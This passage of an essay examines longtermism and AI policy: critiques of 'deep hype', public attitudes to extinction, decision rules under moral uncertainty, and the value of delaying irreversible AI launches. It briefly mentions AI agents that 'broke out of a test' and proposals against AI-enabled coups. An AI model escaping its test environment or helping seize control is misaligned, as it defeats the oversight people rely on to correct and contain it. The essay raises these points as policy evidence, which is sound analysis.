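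Their remedy is for longtermists to commit to asking governments only for what passes a cost-benefit test, plus any additional amount that citizens are willing to pay. They compare this to Parfit's story of a stranded hitchhiker, whom a driver will rescue only if he believes the hitchhiker's promise to pay him later. Once the hitchhiker is safe, he no longer needs the driver and has a reason to break his promise. Longtermists could likewise abandon their commitment once it stops serving their aims, as OpenAI dropped its profit cap when the cap became expensive.

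Belsunces Gonçalves overstates the case by writing that longtermists generally treat concentrated wealth and power as essential for steering civilisation. Some of the most detailed proposals for preventing an AI-enabled coup come from Forethought, where the longtermist MacAskill works.

The third charge is that cosmic claims serve the people who use them to raise money. Belsunces Gonçalves defines "deep hype" as long-term overpromising about how a technology will transform civilisation. Ordinary hype usually ends in disappointment within a few years, but nobody can check a promise about an undefined future, so such a promise can attract investment for much longer. Venture capitalists can also present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. SpaceX's prospectus fits this description well because it offers expansion into space as a reason to buy shares.

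Gebru and Torres also argue, in an abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, that engineers can test a system with a specific use but can't properly test something as undefined as "AGI" for safety. They are right that no test could show a system to be safe for every purpose, but engineers can still check whether a particular model can hack into a bank.

A claim can be true even if people profit from it. Many researchers with no AI company to finance also think that AI could kill everyone, and Amodei's call to slow down is unlikely to help sell shares. Some claims about AI are also easier to check than the theory of deep hype suggests. Anyone can look at a company's revenue, or at what its agents did when they broke out of a test. An investor or a regulator can judge a developer on that evidence and give no weight to its claims about galaxies.

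### What the public thinks

A policy that depends on citizens' willingness to pay needs evidence of what they want, and there isn't much. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, in which only 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. In a 2022 study by Caviola and colleagues, people tended to think that creating happy people is good.

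Shulman and Thornley take these results as a sign that longtermist arguments could persuade many more people. The 77% is easy to understand, because it makes sense to mind losing a wonderful future more than losing an ordinary one. The rise from 23% to 50% is more puzzling, and since a simple prompt produced it, many people probably have no settled opinion for a government to follow.

People may also judge extinction to be terrible without being willing to pay to prevent it. The $5 a year is an illustration, not a survey result. If only 23% of Americans were willing to pay it, the budget for refuges would fall from $1.65 billion to about $380 million.

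### Rules for people who are unsure

Someone who doesn't know which moral view is right could average over all of them, weighting each by how likely it is to be right, but the view with the largest numbers would almost always determine the result. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the number of future lives, a dollar spent on AI safety still does 4,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets. A donor who averaged would therefore choose AI safety even if she thought there was only a one-in-1,000 chance that those lives matter.

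She could instead divide her money according to how plausible she finds each view. If she gave a 1% chance to the view that counts future lives, she would spend $10,000 out of $1 million on AI safety and the rest on nets. She would then not give one view the whole budget just because its numbers are bigger. The rule is less useful for decisions that can't be divided, such as whether a company should launch a superintelligence. In such cases, people with different views could trade. Those who care most about the far future might set the safety standards for AI and leave the health budget to those who care most about people alive now.

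Another rule is to prefer steps that people can reverse, so that they can use what they learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 90% chance of being safe. Launching it brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 500 if it isn't, so launching now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Waiting a year lowers the benefit to 90. If tests during that year would reveal any danger, the developer would cancel an unsafe launch, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 90 = 81. Even tests that caught a fifth of unsafe systems would make waiting slightly better than launching now.

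But if people could undo a bad launch, so that the loss was only 50, launching now would be worth 85 and waiting would be a mistake. Jones mentions a similar result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that delaying a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since some people will die before the benefits arrive.

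The same reasoning favours not settling permanently who decides. A government could lease asteroids to companies for 30 years instead of giving them permanent ownership, and a law on AI could expire unless parliament renewed it. If the people in charge turned out to be wrong about what makes a future good, others could still change course. Sharing profits, as OpenAI's cap was meant to do, doesn't achieve this, because people can receive money without having any say in decisions.

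But somebody would have to enforce such limits, and an enforcer strong enough to stop every developer from taking permanent control could take it for itself. Dividing the job among several governments would reduce that danger, but they would probably act more slowly, and any one of them could refuse to act.
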